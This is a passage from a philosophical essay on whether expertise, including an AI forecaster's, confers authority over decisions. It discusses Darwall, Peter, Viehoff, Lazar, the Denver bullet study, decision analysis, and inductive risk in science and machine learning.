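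Estlund doesn't define a qualified view by its popularity, so the charge of circularity is not quite right. He also admits that his requirement has to be true, not merely widely accepted. But he still has to say who is qualified, and people like Caplan will dispute his answer. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, thinks it is unclear whether there is any principled way to distinguish the qualified from the unqualified.

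Lippert-Rasmussen adds that Estlund's requirement doesn't block every form of rule by the knowledgeable. Citizens who could never agree on who has the best political judgement might all accept an engineer's veto over unsafe bridges. His own, more modest argument is that how a decision is made can affect which options are available. Suppose that patients who know an AI will decide for them come to hospital late, when the best remaining treatment is worth 60 on some scale. Patients who make the final decision themselves come earlier, when they can choose between treatments worth 80 and 70. Even if they choose the worse treatment, they get 70, which is more than the 60 they would get from an AI that chose perfectly.

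Whether patients would react this way is an empirical question. If they didn't, Lippert-Rasmussen's argument would give no reason to leave the decision with them. The argument is about which procedure has the best results, so it cannot explain why Johnson may refuse an operation that would clearly benefit him.

### Advice and authority

Darwall holds that knowledge alone gives nobody the standing to make demands, because a person can issue binding commands only if she has the standing to hold others to account for disobeying them. *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (Peter, 2019) describes Darwall's example of a financial expert who knows exactly how a client should save for retirement. Even if the client would do best by treating her advice as an order, Darwall thinks she has no authority over him, because he isn't accountable to her. If he ignores her, he is being foolish, but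 he hasn't violated any right of hers to his obedience.

The example is a problem for Raz's normal justification thesis, which bases authority on people doing better by obeying. Raz replied that expertise alone is not enough, but that it counts when mixed with other considerations, such as a need for coordination. The legal philosopher Kenneth Himma criticises the thesis more broadly. He argues that it is false whether it is about when a person has good practical reason to accept somebody as an authority or about when a state has a moral right to rule. The answers to these two questions can differ, since B would be unwise to refuse surgery, but the surgeon would have no right to operate if B refused.

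Peter agrees with Darwall that expertise is neither sufficient nor necessary for legitimate authority, but she denies that it is the wrong kind of basis for it. People can hold themselves accountable for what they believe, including what they believe they ought to do, so expert knowledge can affect what they are accountable for doing. She thinks advice becomes authority when a directive triggers a reason that people already had. For example, drivers all have a reason to keep to the same side of the road, and once an authority tells them to keep left, that reason requires them to do so.

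Choosing left over right takes no expertise, so this example shows the value of coordination more than the value of knowledge. Peter's example of a flight attendant directing an evacuation shows the value of both, because the passengers need a single set of instructions from somebody who knows how to get them out. She thinks an attendant who panicked and shouted random instructions would have no legitimate authority, even if the instructions happened to work. An AI system that sends ambulances to emergencies might similarly combine knowledge and coordination. But A's operation doesn't require many people to act together, so on Peter's account the AI's recommendation to A looks like advice, however accurate it is.

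Peter also thinks that expertise tends to reach its limits quickly in politics. Questions about abortion, climate change or social services involve facts and values that are hard to establish, so people can reasonably contest what experts claim. Authority then has to rest on mutual accountability. For example, two people in a dispute can appoint an arbitrator and hold themselves to the ruling without believing it must be correct. But an authority that ignores robust expertise loses legitimacy. A government that closed schools against the advice of a reliable forecaster could lose legitimacy in this way, although the forecaster would not gain the right to take over.

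### Whether people can identify the expert

Viehoff accepts that expertise can sometimes create a duty to obey. In his example, a passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor on board who can't carry out the resuscitation herself tells another passenger what to do. The helper has a duty to try to save the patient, and following the doctor's instructions is the best way to do it, so the helper ought to obey. But the doctor's authority depends on the helper's duty to try to save the patient. If there were no good reason to resuscitate him, perhaps because he had refused resuscitation in advance, her instructions would not create one.

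In this case, obedience compensates for knowledge that the helper lacks. Viehoff thinks this is the only plausible way for expertise to justify authority, and it works only if people can identify the expert reliably enough. Suppose a citizen can answer 70 out of 100 moral questions correctly, and a real expert can answer 90. The citizen follows the real expert on 75 of the questions but an impostor on the other 25. If the impostor is always wrong, the citizen gets 67.5 right on average, fewer than the 70 they would get by deciding alone.

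Viehoff says people usually have to be quite a bit better at identifying the expert than at answering the questions themselves. This seems too strict, because impostors are sometimes right. If the impostor were right half the time, the citizen would get an average of 80 right, and deferring would be worthwhile.

People can often identify technical experts without sharing their skills. Viehoff can't make shoes, but he can tell whether a shoemaker's shoes fit him. Pilkington (2025), in *Value of Expertise*, links the growth of doctors' authority to laboratory science and the demonstrable success of the germ theory of disease. A supposed moral expert is harder to check, because people can only compare the expert's past judgements with their own. People with different moral views will therefore choose different experts. But political authority has to bind most people in a territory, so no single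 moral expert is likely to have it.

People might instead use some visible sign to agree on an expert, as children obey their parents without knowing why parents know better. Viehoff thinks such a policy is very unlikely to be worth adopting in politics. People can agree more easily on the technical part of a decision, because even those with very different values can check an AI's forecasts against what happens.

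Viehoff also distinguishes obeying people because they are experts from appointing experts to offices that have authority for some other reason. If a hospital board mistakenly makes the second-best candidate its chief surgeon, that candidate has the authority rather than the best one. So a legislature could give an AI a defined role because of its accuracy, but the role's authority would come from the legislature. In a similar case Viehoff mentions, citizens who have decided democratically to minimise the spread of a disease may then have a duty to follow the government's chief scientist on how to do it.

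### Power exercised through AI systems

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, applies this kind of reasoning to AI directly. In his sense, people have power over others if they can significantly affect their interests, options, beliefs or desires. Officials and companies already use AI to exercise such power over bail, welfare and healthcare. Lazar thinks good results are not enough to justify it, because being subject to someone else's power threatens people's freedom, their equality with others and their ability to govern themselves collectively. He therefore sets three standards:

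- Substantive justification requires that people use power for justified ends.
- Procedural legitimacy requires that they use it in the right way, such as by treating like cases alike, explaining their decisions and letting people contest them.
- Proper authority requires that the right people use it.

Lazar illustrates the last standard with phone apps for tracing contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic. To work properly on most phones, the apps had to use a protocol that Apple and Google had developed. The companies chose a decentralised design, which gave more weight to privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. Lazar objects that, whether or not they struck the right balance, the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries, not to two technology companies.

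Such choices matter more when AI spreads them widely. One doctor's assumption that u is 0.60 for everyone affects only that doctor's patients, but a developer who builds it into software used by a thousand hospitals affects the patients at all of them. Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. By choosing one definition of fairness over another, the company behind it could influence thousands of bail decisions across the United States. Previously, no individual could have done this without going through legislatures or courts.

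In most such cases, the people who control the system are the ones exercising power. But Lazar thinks an AI system very likely has power of its own if it can substantially affect people, could have done otherwise and isn't under anyone's effective control. Darwall's requirement would then be very hard to meet, because patients would have nobody to hold to account for what the system did.

### Who has the standing to decide

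Something other than expertise must give people the right to decide, or nobody could make a binding decision. In medicine, that right usually belongs to the patient. *Davis v. Davis* suggests one reason. The Tennessee Supreme Court rejected the trial judge's reasoning and held that only the Davises had the authority to decide whether to continue the fertility treatment, because nobody else would bear the consequences as they would. Their authority didn't depend on knowing more about embryos than the doctors did. The same reason applies to A and B. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015), the UK Supreme Court also treated the choice between treatments as the patient's.

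But more than one person can bear the consequences. By 1992 Mary Sue Davis wanted to donate the embryos to another couple and Junior Davis wanted to discard them. The court gave them equal standing but still had to choose between them. It ruled that the person who wants to avoid parenthood should ordinarily prevail if the other has a reasonable chance of becoming a parent some other way, but it did not give that person an automatic veto. The court could settle the dispute because the law gave it that role, not because judges knew more about parenthood.

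Closing schools affects almost everyone, and no single person's consent could authorise it. On Lazar's account of collective self-determination, the standing to authorise a closure belongs to the public, who can exercise it through the people they elect. A forecaster can tell the public how many infections a closure would prevent, but it is still for the public to decide how much lost learning that is worth, even if the forecaster has a wise view about it.

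But bearing the consequences can't fully explain who has the right to decide. An offender bears the consequences of a sentence more than anyone else, yet hardly anyone thinks offenders should choose their own. A judge decides on behalf of the public and has to follow the law, and a higher court can usually overrule the decision. Because the judge's authority is delegated, the judge can consult an AI but can't hand it the decision unless the law allows this.

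The argument from standing does not favour humans as such. The doctor has no more right than the AI to operate on B without consent. B could tell the hospital to do whatever the AI recommends, just as a legislature could authorise an AI to decide certain benefit claims. For B's permission to mean much, B would need to know that the AI assumes a u of 0.60 and be able to withdraw the permission before the operation.

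The argument does not excuse a doctor who ignores the better forecast. B, not the AI, has the right to decide, but B needs the AI's forecast to use that right well.

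## The case for dividing the decision among its best judges

B could use the AI's forecast without obeying the AI if the hospital divided the decision so that nobody led all of it. The AI would estimate the chance of recovery, the doctor would correct that estimate to account for B living alone, and B would supply u, the value B puts on life without surgery. The hospital would then offer the operation if the corrected estimate exceeded u.

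On this view, the best judge of each part settles only that part, and a rule agreed in advance combines the answers. This prevents the forecaster's opinion about how much risk B should accept, or B's hopes for a good outcome, from influencing the estimate of the odds. But someone still has to decide how to divide the decision and write the rule.

### The Denver ammunition study

The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman tried this approach on a dispute about police bullets, which they described in *Science* in 1976. In 1974, the Denver Police Department had decided to replace its round-nosed handgun ammunition because too many people shot with it might still be able to fire back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. Its supporters claimed that it flattened on impact, which made it better at stopping people and less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties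 Union, minority groups and others replied that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets under another name and caused far worse injuries. The dispute also led to a proposed law, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974).

Both sides brought in ballistics experts, and everyone argued for or against particular bullets. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), explains what Hammond and Adelman thought had gone wrong. People were mixing up what a bullet should achieve with what each bullet would do, so policymakers were acting as poor ballistics experts and ballistics experts as poor policymakers. Hammond and Adelman separated the two questions as follows:

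1. They asked the policymakers what mattered in a bullet. The answers came down to stopping effectiveness (the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the chance of serious injury and the chance of harm to bystanders.
2. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on these three dimensions.
3. The policymakers could not agree on how much weight each dimension should get, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights.
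4. A formula combined the weights with the experts' ratings.

The ratings showed that stopping effectiveness depended mostly on the width of the entry wound, while serious injury and danger to bystanders depended mostly on how far the bullet penetrated. A more effective bullet therefore didn't have to be a more harmful one, though both sides had argued as if it did. The formula picked out a bullet that was better than the old one on all three dimensions and less likely to cause injury than the one the police had recommended. Hammond and Adelman reported that the city council and all the other parties accepted it, and that the police were using it.

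The weights mattered less than one might expect. The following bullets and scores are invented, and a higher score is always better.

| Bullet | Stopping | Avoiding serious injury | Safety of bystanders | Score with equal weights | Score with half the weight on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 40 | 40 | 53.3 | 60 |
| Q | 50 | 60 | 60 | 56.7 | 55 |
| R | 70 | 65 | 65 | 66.7 | 67.5 |

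Whether P is better than Q depends on the weights, but R beats Q on every dimension, so it is better than Q whatever the weights are. The new Denver bullet likewise beat the old one on every dimension, which is why people who disagreed about the weights could all prefer it. Dawes adds that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet when stopping effectiveness and harm were considered together, so any set of weights would have led to one of those eight. The experts' ratings therefore narrowed the choice to eight bullets, and the weights were needed only to choose among them.

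But equal weights were not neutral, because the experts' ratings for serious injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. Counting them separately gave two-thirds of the weight to what was nearly a single measurement, which is why Q ranks ahead of P in the invented example. Someone who thought that stopping an armed attacker mattered as much as everything else combined would have had good reason to object to them.

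Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, call the study perhaps the best known and most influential of its kind. But the account of its success comes from the people who ran it, and no other city tried a different procedure on the same dispute. The parties might have agreed just as readily if someone had simply shown them a safer and more effective bullet. Still, the study shows that separating the questions can uncover such an option when arguing about favourite bullets has hidden it.

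### Probabilities from one source and values from another

Adelman later drew a general lesson from the Denver case, which Dhami and Mumpower summarise. Policymakers should be responsible for judgements of value and technical experts for judgements of fact, and an explicit model should combine the two. Decision analysis, the study of how to make hard choices systematically, has a standard way of doing this. The analyst lists the options and the possible outcomes of each. One source gives the probability of every outcome, and another gives its value. The expected value of an option is then

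p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ,

where each p is the probability of an outcome and each v is its value. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total.

So far, surgery has had only two possible outcomes, full recovery and death. Suppose it could also leave B alive but dependent on carers, with probabilities of 0.62 for full recovery, 0.20 for dependence and 0.18 for death. If B gives dependence a value of 0.50, surgery is worth 0.62 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.72, which is more than B's u of 0.65. If B values it at 0.10, surgery is worth only 0.64, and B should not have it. The forecaster can estimate the probability of dependence and B can judge its value without sharing each other's knowledge, as long as they agree on what "dependent on carers" means.

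The method works only if the forecaster reports an honest probability. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance of recovery in the original case is 0.80 but reports 0.70 to be safe. After the doctor subtracts 0.08, B's chance appears to be 0.62, and B misses out on an operation worth having. B's u already accounts for B's fear of death, so the forecaster's caution counts that fear twice.

Expected value also does not account for acts that are wrong whatever the outcome, such as operating on a patient who refuses. A sensible rule would therefore exclude such acts before comparing the remaining options.

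Dawes thinks it is usually a mistake to combine the same probabilities and values by judgement instead of with a formula, because people are much better at knowing what to look for than at combining what they find. He cites a study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors rated several features of each biopsy and then judged how severe the disease was overall. A statistical formula that combined their ratings of the features predicted how long the patients survived, but the doctors' overall judgements did not.

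In that study, people could check the formula against survival, but nobody can use outcomes to check whether a formula has used the right u. So Einhorn's result is good evidence for using formulas within the technical part of a decision, but weaker evidence for using them to combine that part with the moral one.

### Aims and means

The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a political version of this division in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). Citizens choose their society's aims, including how to trade them off against each other, and legislators, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. Christiano bases his case for democracy on equality, and the division gives citizens an equal say over these aims without requiring them all to master epidemiology or tax law.

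In a 2012 essay, Christiano responds to the worry that citizens might lose control of experts whose work they can't follow. He answers that different groups' understanding overlaps. Few politicians can assess an economic model, but they may have advisers who understand economists well enough to question them, and journalists and interest groups can question the advisers. He also thinks expert opinion should act as a filter, so that politicians may choose among policies based on theories experts take seriously but should not rely on theories experts have rejected.

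It is hard to state aims completely enough for this to work. If citizens told officials only to minimise deaths from an epidemic, closing schools for years might be the best means. Citizens would object, because they also care about education. They would need to say in advance how much lost learning they would accept to prevent a death, and whether the answer changes if the children who lose most are already behind. No electorate has ever given instructions this detailed, so the officials who choose the means will also fill in some of the aims. They can still follow Christiano's division by filling these gaps as citizens would want, not as they themselves prefer.

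### Prediction and judgement

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply a similar division to AI in *Prediction Machines* (2018). They describe AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper. They define prediction as using information one has to produce information one lacks, which includes diagnosing a disease as well as forecasting its course. They distinguish it from judgement, which they define as working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation.

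Suppose an AI estimates a 5% chance that a card payment is fraudulent. A fraudulent payment would cost the bank $400, and blocking an honest customer would cost it $30 in lost goodwill. Approving the payment has an expected cost of 0.05 × $400 = $20, and blocking it has an expected cost of 0.95 × $30 = $28.50, so the bank should approve it. If blocking an honest customer cost only $10, the expected cost of blocking would fall to $9.50, and the bank should block the payment. The right decision therefore depends on the bank's judgement about its customers as well as the AI's prediction.

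Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that cheaper prediction makes human judgement more valuable, much as cheaper coffee increases the demand for sugar. People can exercise that judgement in advance, as the bank does when it sets the costs once for millions of payments, or they can wait for the prediction and then think about the case. Waiting makes more sense when cases are rare and varied, because working out the right action for every possible situation would take too long.

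This resembles Christiano's division, but the reasons are different. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assign judgement to people because people are currently the best source of it, and they accept that a machine with enough examples could learn to predict a person's judgement. If an AI could predict B's u more reliably than B could state it, B would have less reason to supply it under their argument. Christiano's argument would still apply, because he thinks citizens are entitled to choose their aims whether or not someone else could predict them.

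### Choosing which factors a person reviews

Both divisions draw a fixed line between facts and values. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, propose a more flexible arrangement, in which an AI rates every factor of a case and a person reviews only those where a human opinion would help most. They developed it for decisions based on long documents, such as medical records or scientific papers, where expert time is scarce.

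Tan and colleagues show that the factors people should review are not necessarily the most important ones, or those on which the AI and humans disagree most. If an AI always rates clarity 0.2 higher than people do, its ratings can be corrected by subtracting 0.2, so a person adds nothing by checking them. An AI that gives every paper the same mark for originality may be closer to the human ratings on average, but its marks can't be used to identify which papers are original.

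Their rule therefore looks at the part of the human rating that one could not have predicted from the AI's ratings. In its simplest form, it gives each factor a score of β² × V. V is how much this unpredictable part varies from case to case, and β is how strongly it affects the predicted outcome. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Factor | β | V | β² × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 3 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
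| Importance | 5 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Style | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A person with time for only one factor should review soundness. Importance has a stronger effect on the outcome, but the AI already predicts most of what a person would say about it. The AI is worst at predicting human views on style, but those views hardly affect the outcome.

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided peer review into ten aspects, including originality, clarity and ethics, and tried to predict each paper's average score from its reviewers on a scale from 1 to 10. They deliberately used inexpensive AI models, because they had large-scale use in mind. With one of these, GPT-5-mini, the average errors were as follows:

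| Information used | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| The AI's own overall score | 1.87 |
| A statistical model using the AI's ratings of ten aspects | about 0.70 |
| A statistical model using human ratings of all ten aspects | 0.481 |
| A statistical model using the AI's ratings plus human ratings of three aspects | 0.475 |

The AI was very poor at judging whole papers, and recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 that the conference had rejected. But its ratings, combined with human opinions on three aspects, worked about as well as human opinions on all ten. With the other two AI models, the error was at most 0.013 points higher than with all the human ratings.

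These results are probably too optimistic, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. The reviewers had not rated the ten aspects separately, so an AI extracted those ratings from their written reviews. The same reviewers had also given the scores that the model was meant to predict. In a stricter test, Tan and colleagues used one reviewer's ratings to predict the other reviewers' average score. Three aspects then provided 88.7% to 94.5% of the improvement that all ten provided over the AI alone. But even this test measures agreement with past reviewers, who may have been wrong about which papers were good.

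The flexibility also turned out to be unnecessary. With three aspects to choose, the rule always picked whether evidence supported the claims, originality, and significance, so a fixed list of those three would have done exactly as well. The rule was still useful for finding the list, since predictions were clearly worse when aspects were chosen at random or by where the AI and the reviewers seemed most likely to disagree.

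The first aspect the rule assigned to people, evidence for the claims, is one of the most technical of the ten. So the best way to divide a decision between people and a particular AI may not be to leave values to people and facts to the AI. These AI models were weak at checking evidence, and with a stronger model, the rule might assign people different aspects.

Tan and colleagues divide the work of assessing a paper, but they want a qualified person, rather than their formula, to judge the whole and decide whether to accept it. That person would have the AI's ratings, the human ratings and a record of what no human has checked, and could override the recommendation or order a full review.

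### Who draws the division

Whoever divides a decision into parts can influence the result without giving an opinion on any of them. In Denver, a policymaker worried about public trust in the police might have wanted a fourth dimension. The formula could include that dimension only if someone put it on the list.

Using a statistical rule to divide the decision doesn't avoid the problem. In the ICLR tests, the rule never assigned ethics to a human reviewer. Fewer than 4% of reviews discussed ethics, so human ratings of it hardly varied and were of little use in predicting scores. But a paper that describes a harmful experiment should still be scrutinised, even if such papers are rare. Tan and colleagues recommend that the organisation in charge choose some factors, such as ethics, safety and legal compliance, that people will always review. In their tests, protecting ethics took only one extra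 human rating per paper and changed the average error by no more than 0.0071 points. Choosing which factors to protect is still a moral judgement, and measuring predictive accuracy can't settle it.

People in a heated dispute may also refuse to separate facts from values. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, by the sociologist Allan Mazur with Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, describes an attempt to get opposing experts to separate them. In the 1970s, residents of New York and Minnesota were fighting plans for very high-voltage power lines. Marino and Becker were scientists who thought the lines might damage people's health. Mazur refereed between them and four experts who thought the lines were safe. He wanted to know whether hostile experts could agree on what they disagreed about.

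Marino and Becker began with claims that nobody could refute. To disprove that the lines' electric fields "can cause biological effects", for example, the other side would have had to rule out every possible effect. After hearing the criticisms, they wrote a new list, in which they claimed that people who had lived with the fields of a particular type of line for as little as five years would differ measurably from other people in, for example, growth, blood pressure and reaction time. One opponent still found the list almost impossible to test, but two others found it specific enough to disagree with. The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had thought that one opponent considered any biological effect impossible, but he told Mazur that he didn't.

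Mazur showed that a referee can separate the facts from the policy. But the experts who thought the lines were safe then refused to debate the facts in public, some because they feared that a debate would make their critics look credible. A division of labour requires people to take part even when they expect to lose, so a referee may need legal powers that Mazur did not have.

A deeper objection is that facts and values are too closely connected to separate. *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning* argues for abandoning the ideal of value-free science. One common reason for abandoning it is inductive risk, which means that how much evidence a scientist should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Mazur replies that the separation doesn't have to be total, because values can stay mixed with the facts if everyone in the dispute shares them or if they are too subtle to affect the decision.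 This seems right for many disputes, but it doesn't help when a forecaster's hidden caution turns B away from surgery.

### Parts without a clear best judge

Sometimes nobody is clearly the best judge of a part. Suppose two equally good AI systems disagree about the chance of recovery, with one giving 0.80 and the other 0.70. After the deduction for living alone, the figures are 0.72 and 0.62. Both are too low for A, who would want a chance of at least 0.75, so the hospital can leave the disagreement unresolved. But B would want at least 0.65, and only the first figure is high enough, so in B's case the disagreement is worth spending time on.

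Combining several imperfect judges can also help. When Tan and colleagues used a single reviewer's ratings on all ten aspects, the errors were 0.685 to 0.718 points, because one reviewer's opinion is a poor guide to the average. The AI's ratings plus the same reviewer's ratings on only two aspects gave errors of 0.632 to 0.708 points, lower in every comparison.

The best judge of the contextual part may change from case to case. The doctor knew that B lived alone, but a neighbour might know that B's daughter plans to move in after the operation. If the rule always assigned this part to the doctor, the doctor would judge it without knowing this, so the rule would have to let other people contribute.

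The moral part is different, because people can disagree about it without any of them being a worse judge. Averaging u for patients A and B would give 0.70, which is neither patient's value. Each patient's own u should count, because the patient has the standing to decide. In a public decision such as closing schools, a vote can set the weights without showing that the majority knows best.

### Who fixes the rule

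Dawes argues that the exact weights often matter little in forecasting, which should reassure people who worry about choosing the wrong ones. He describes an attempt to predict professors' later ratings of graduate students from three factors: a test score, college grades and the selectivity of the college. The admissions committee's own judgements had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings. A formula that took its weights from past data reached 0.38 on new cases, and one that gave the three factors equal weight reached 0.48.

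But this answer works only when everyone wants to predict the same thing and can check the result. People who disagree about the weights in a moral decision disagree about what matters, and no later rating will show that equal weights were right. Small changes can also reverse a particular choice, as with bullets P and Q.

Even the rule of maximising expected value is open to dispute. It treats a policy that will certainly lead to 100 deaths and one with a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths as equally bad, because both have an expected toll of 100, but many people would rather avoid the risk of a catastrophe. If many people judge each part, an impossibility theorem also limits how well any rule can combine their answers. Choosing a rule therefore requires a judgement about the whole type of decision, even if nobody judges each case as a whole.

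Defenders of dividing the decision can reply that this judgement is easier to make fairly in advance. When a hospital adopts a rule, it doesn't yet know which patients will benefit, and it can publish the rule for patients and doctors to criticise. A legislature could do the same for public decisions. The choice of rule would then belong to people with the standing to make it, and nobody could adjust the weights afterwards to get the result they wanted.

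However, a rule can only use the information its designers thought to ask for. Suppose B accepts the risks of surgery but wants to live long enough to attend a wedding next month. The chance of recovery and B's u don't account for timing. B could miss the wedding if the hospital operates now, but might be able to attend and still recover if it operates in six weeks. The hospital could let someone set the rule aside in such cases, but that person would have to look at the whole decision to recognise them.

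## The case for a separate judge of the whole

Someone who can set the hospital's rule aside for exceptions such as B's wedding is already judging whole decisions. The fourth position makes this the normal way to decide. The AI, the doctor and the patient each contribute what they know, and a judge of the whole combines their answers without having to be the best at any part. People who hold this position think the parts affect one another too much to be judged separately and added up by a formula.

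### Plato's art of the statesman

Plato's *Statesman* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1925) contains an early version of the argument. The main speaker, an unnamed visitor, tries to distinguish the statesman from everyone who might be mistaken for one. He compares the task to refining gold, in which earth and stones are easy to remove but silver and copper are harder because they are so much like gold. The people most like the statesman are orators, generals and judges.

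The visitor points out that knowing music is different from knowing whether one ought to learn it, and that the second kind of knowledge should control the first. He then applies the same distinction to public life:

- An orator knows how to persuade a crowd, but someone else has to decide whether to persuade people, force them or leave them alone.
- A general knows how to fight a war, but not whether to choose war or peace.
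- A good judge applies the law without giving in to bribes, fear or pity, but the law itself comes from the lawgiver.

The statesman decides whether and when the others should act and weaves their work together, but does none of that work himself. In the surgery case, a surgeon would not know from skill at operating that B should wait until after the wedding.

Plato shows that how to fight and whether to fight are different questions, but he doesn't show that different people should answer them. Whether to fight depends partly on whether one can win, and a general usually knows most about that. Plato's statesman is also an expert with his own kind of knowledge, and the visitor dismisses rulers who lack it as impostors. So Plato is arguing for a judge who is best at deciding whether and when to act, and such a person may be hard to find. For cities without one, the visitor ranks a monarchy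 bound by good written laws as the best form of government and a lawless monarchy as the worst. By the same reasoning, a hospital that is unsure of the wisdom of its judge of the whole should make that judge follow some rules.

### How much evidence is enough

Plato's visitor assumes that a general can answer his own question without answering any of the statesman's. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave a reason to doubt that scientists can do the same. He wasn't impressed by the usual arguments that science involves values. People choose research topics for moral reasons, but they do so before the research starts, and scientists can at least try to keep their personal biases out of it. Rudner's own argument is about something scientists do as scientists:

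1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. So scientists have to make value judgements.

For example, we would want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that setting off the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the risk of such mistakes inductive risk.

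Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would take a value judgement, and therefore concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. They should report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. People can act on a hypothesis without accepting it as certain. A skater who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break can reasonably step onto it.

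Jeffrey's main example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. Given the same evidence, a vet might be confident enough to give it to a pet monkey, while a doctor would not give it to a child. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it would deprive the monkey of a vaccine worth having. The scientist can serve both by giving them the probability that the batch contains active virus.

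A and B are in the same position as the child and the monkey. The correct chance of recovery is 0.72, but A wants at least 0.75 and B wants at least 0.65. If an AI labels patients "good candidates" when their chance is above 0.70, it misleads A, and if it raises the cutoff to 0.75, it misleads B. It can avoid misleading either of them by reporting 0.72.

Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.72 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.72, and so has still decided that the evidence was good enough. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypothesis, including one about a probability. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his own view. He also admitted that physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving a probability.

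Rudner seems right that somebody has to decide when a figure is good enough to report, but in practice this decision often matters little. If an AI reports a probability of 0.72 when it should have reported 0.71, it misleads only patients whose u, the value they put on life without surgery, lies between the two figures. Rudner's reply would matter more if value judgements could greatly change the reported probability.

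### Value judgements inside a forecast

Heather Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that they can, because scientists make value judgements long before they calculate a probability. Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats dioxin for two years and then looked for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results for female rats' livers.

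Pathologists examined the same liver slides for the original study, again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review couldn't agree, so they voted, and described four votes out of seven as a consensus.

If a pathologist counts every borderline slide as cancer and the tissue is actually harmless, dioxin will look more dangerous than it is, and regulators may impose needless costs on industry. Counting none of those slides risks leaving the public exposed to a carcinogen. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally reduce the problem, because the same habit would then affect treated and untreated rats alike. But livers from rats given the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning, and most of the borderline slides came from those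 rats.

Toxicologists then had to estimate the effect of doses lower than those in the experiment. Some assumed that dioxin is harmless below a certain threshold, while others assumed that the risk shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero. The study could not settle this because it had only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a 1% increase in cancer. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't.

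So two honest scientists could start from the same slides and report very different risks. An official who followed Jeffrey's advice would receive only the final figures and would not know that someone had already decided whether to be cautious.

In *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, Douglas distinguishes two roles for values. She rejects the direct role, in which a value counts as a reason to believe something, as when a company concludes that dioxin is safe because it wants dioxin to be safe. In the indirect role, values only help determine how much evidence is enough, and they matter less as the evidence improves.

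People who build medical AI face similar choices. Before an AI can learn to predict full recovery, somebody has to decide whether a patient who goes home but now walks with a stick has fully recovered. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson criticises the assumption that values affect machine learning only through the data and the decisions people make with the results, because that assumption leaves out the choices designers make in between.

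How much this matters depends on whether people can check the forecasts. A hospital can check forecasts about surgery against what happens to its patients, but nobody could check the dioxin estimates this way, because the expected effects were too small to see. Douglas's argument is therefore weak for common, unmistakable outcomes such as death after surgery, but much stronger for rare or long-delayed harms and for outcomes that someone has to classify.

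### When an AI reports only a category

Many AI systems don't follow Jeffrey's advice, because they report a category or a recommendation instead of a probability. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, studies systems that sort cases into two categories, such as patients with and without cancer. He argues that building such a system involves minimising the inductive risk of its intended uses. If missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as ordering a needless biopsy, an AI should flag every patient whose chance of cancer is above 1 in 20, the point at which the two mistakes have equal expected harm. If missing a cancer is only four times as bad, it should flag patients above 1 in 5. The same forecast of a 10% chance would therefore lead to a biopsy under the first policy but not under the second.

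A category can mislead even when it involves no such policy. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient with chest discomfort. An AI works out how likely each possible cause is but reports only the most likely one, acid reflux. The last column shows the expected number of deaths or cardiac arrests within 30 days among 1,000 patients like this one.

| Cause | Probability | Risk of death or cardiac arrest with this cause | Expected per 1,000 patients |
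|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 52% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Acute coronary syndrome (such as a heart attack) | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| Tear in the aorta | 4% | 50% | 20 |

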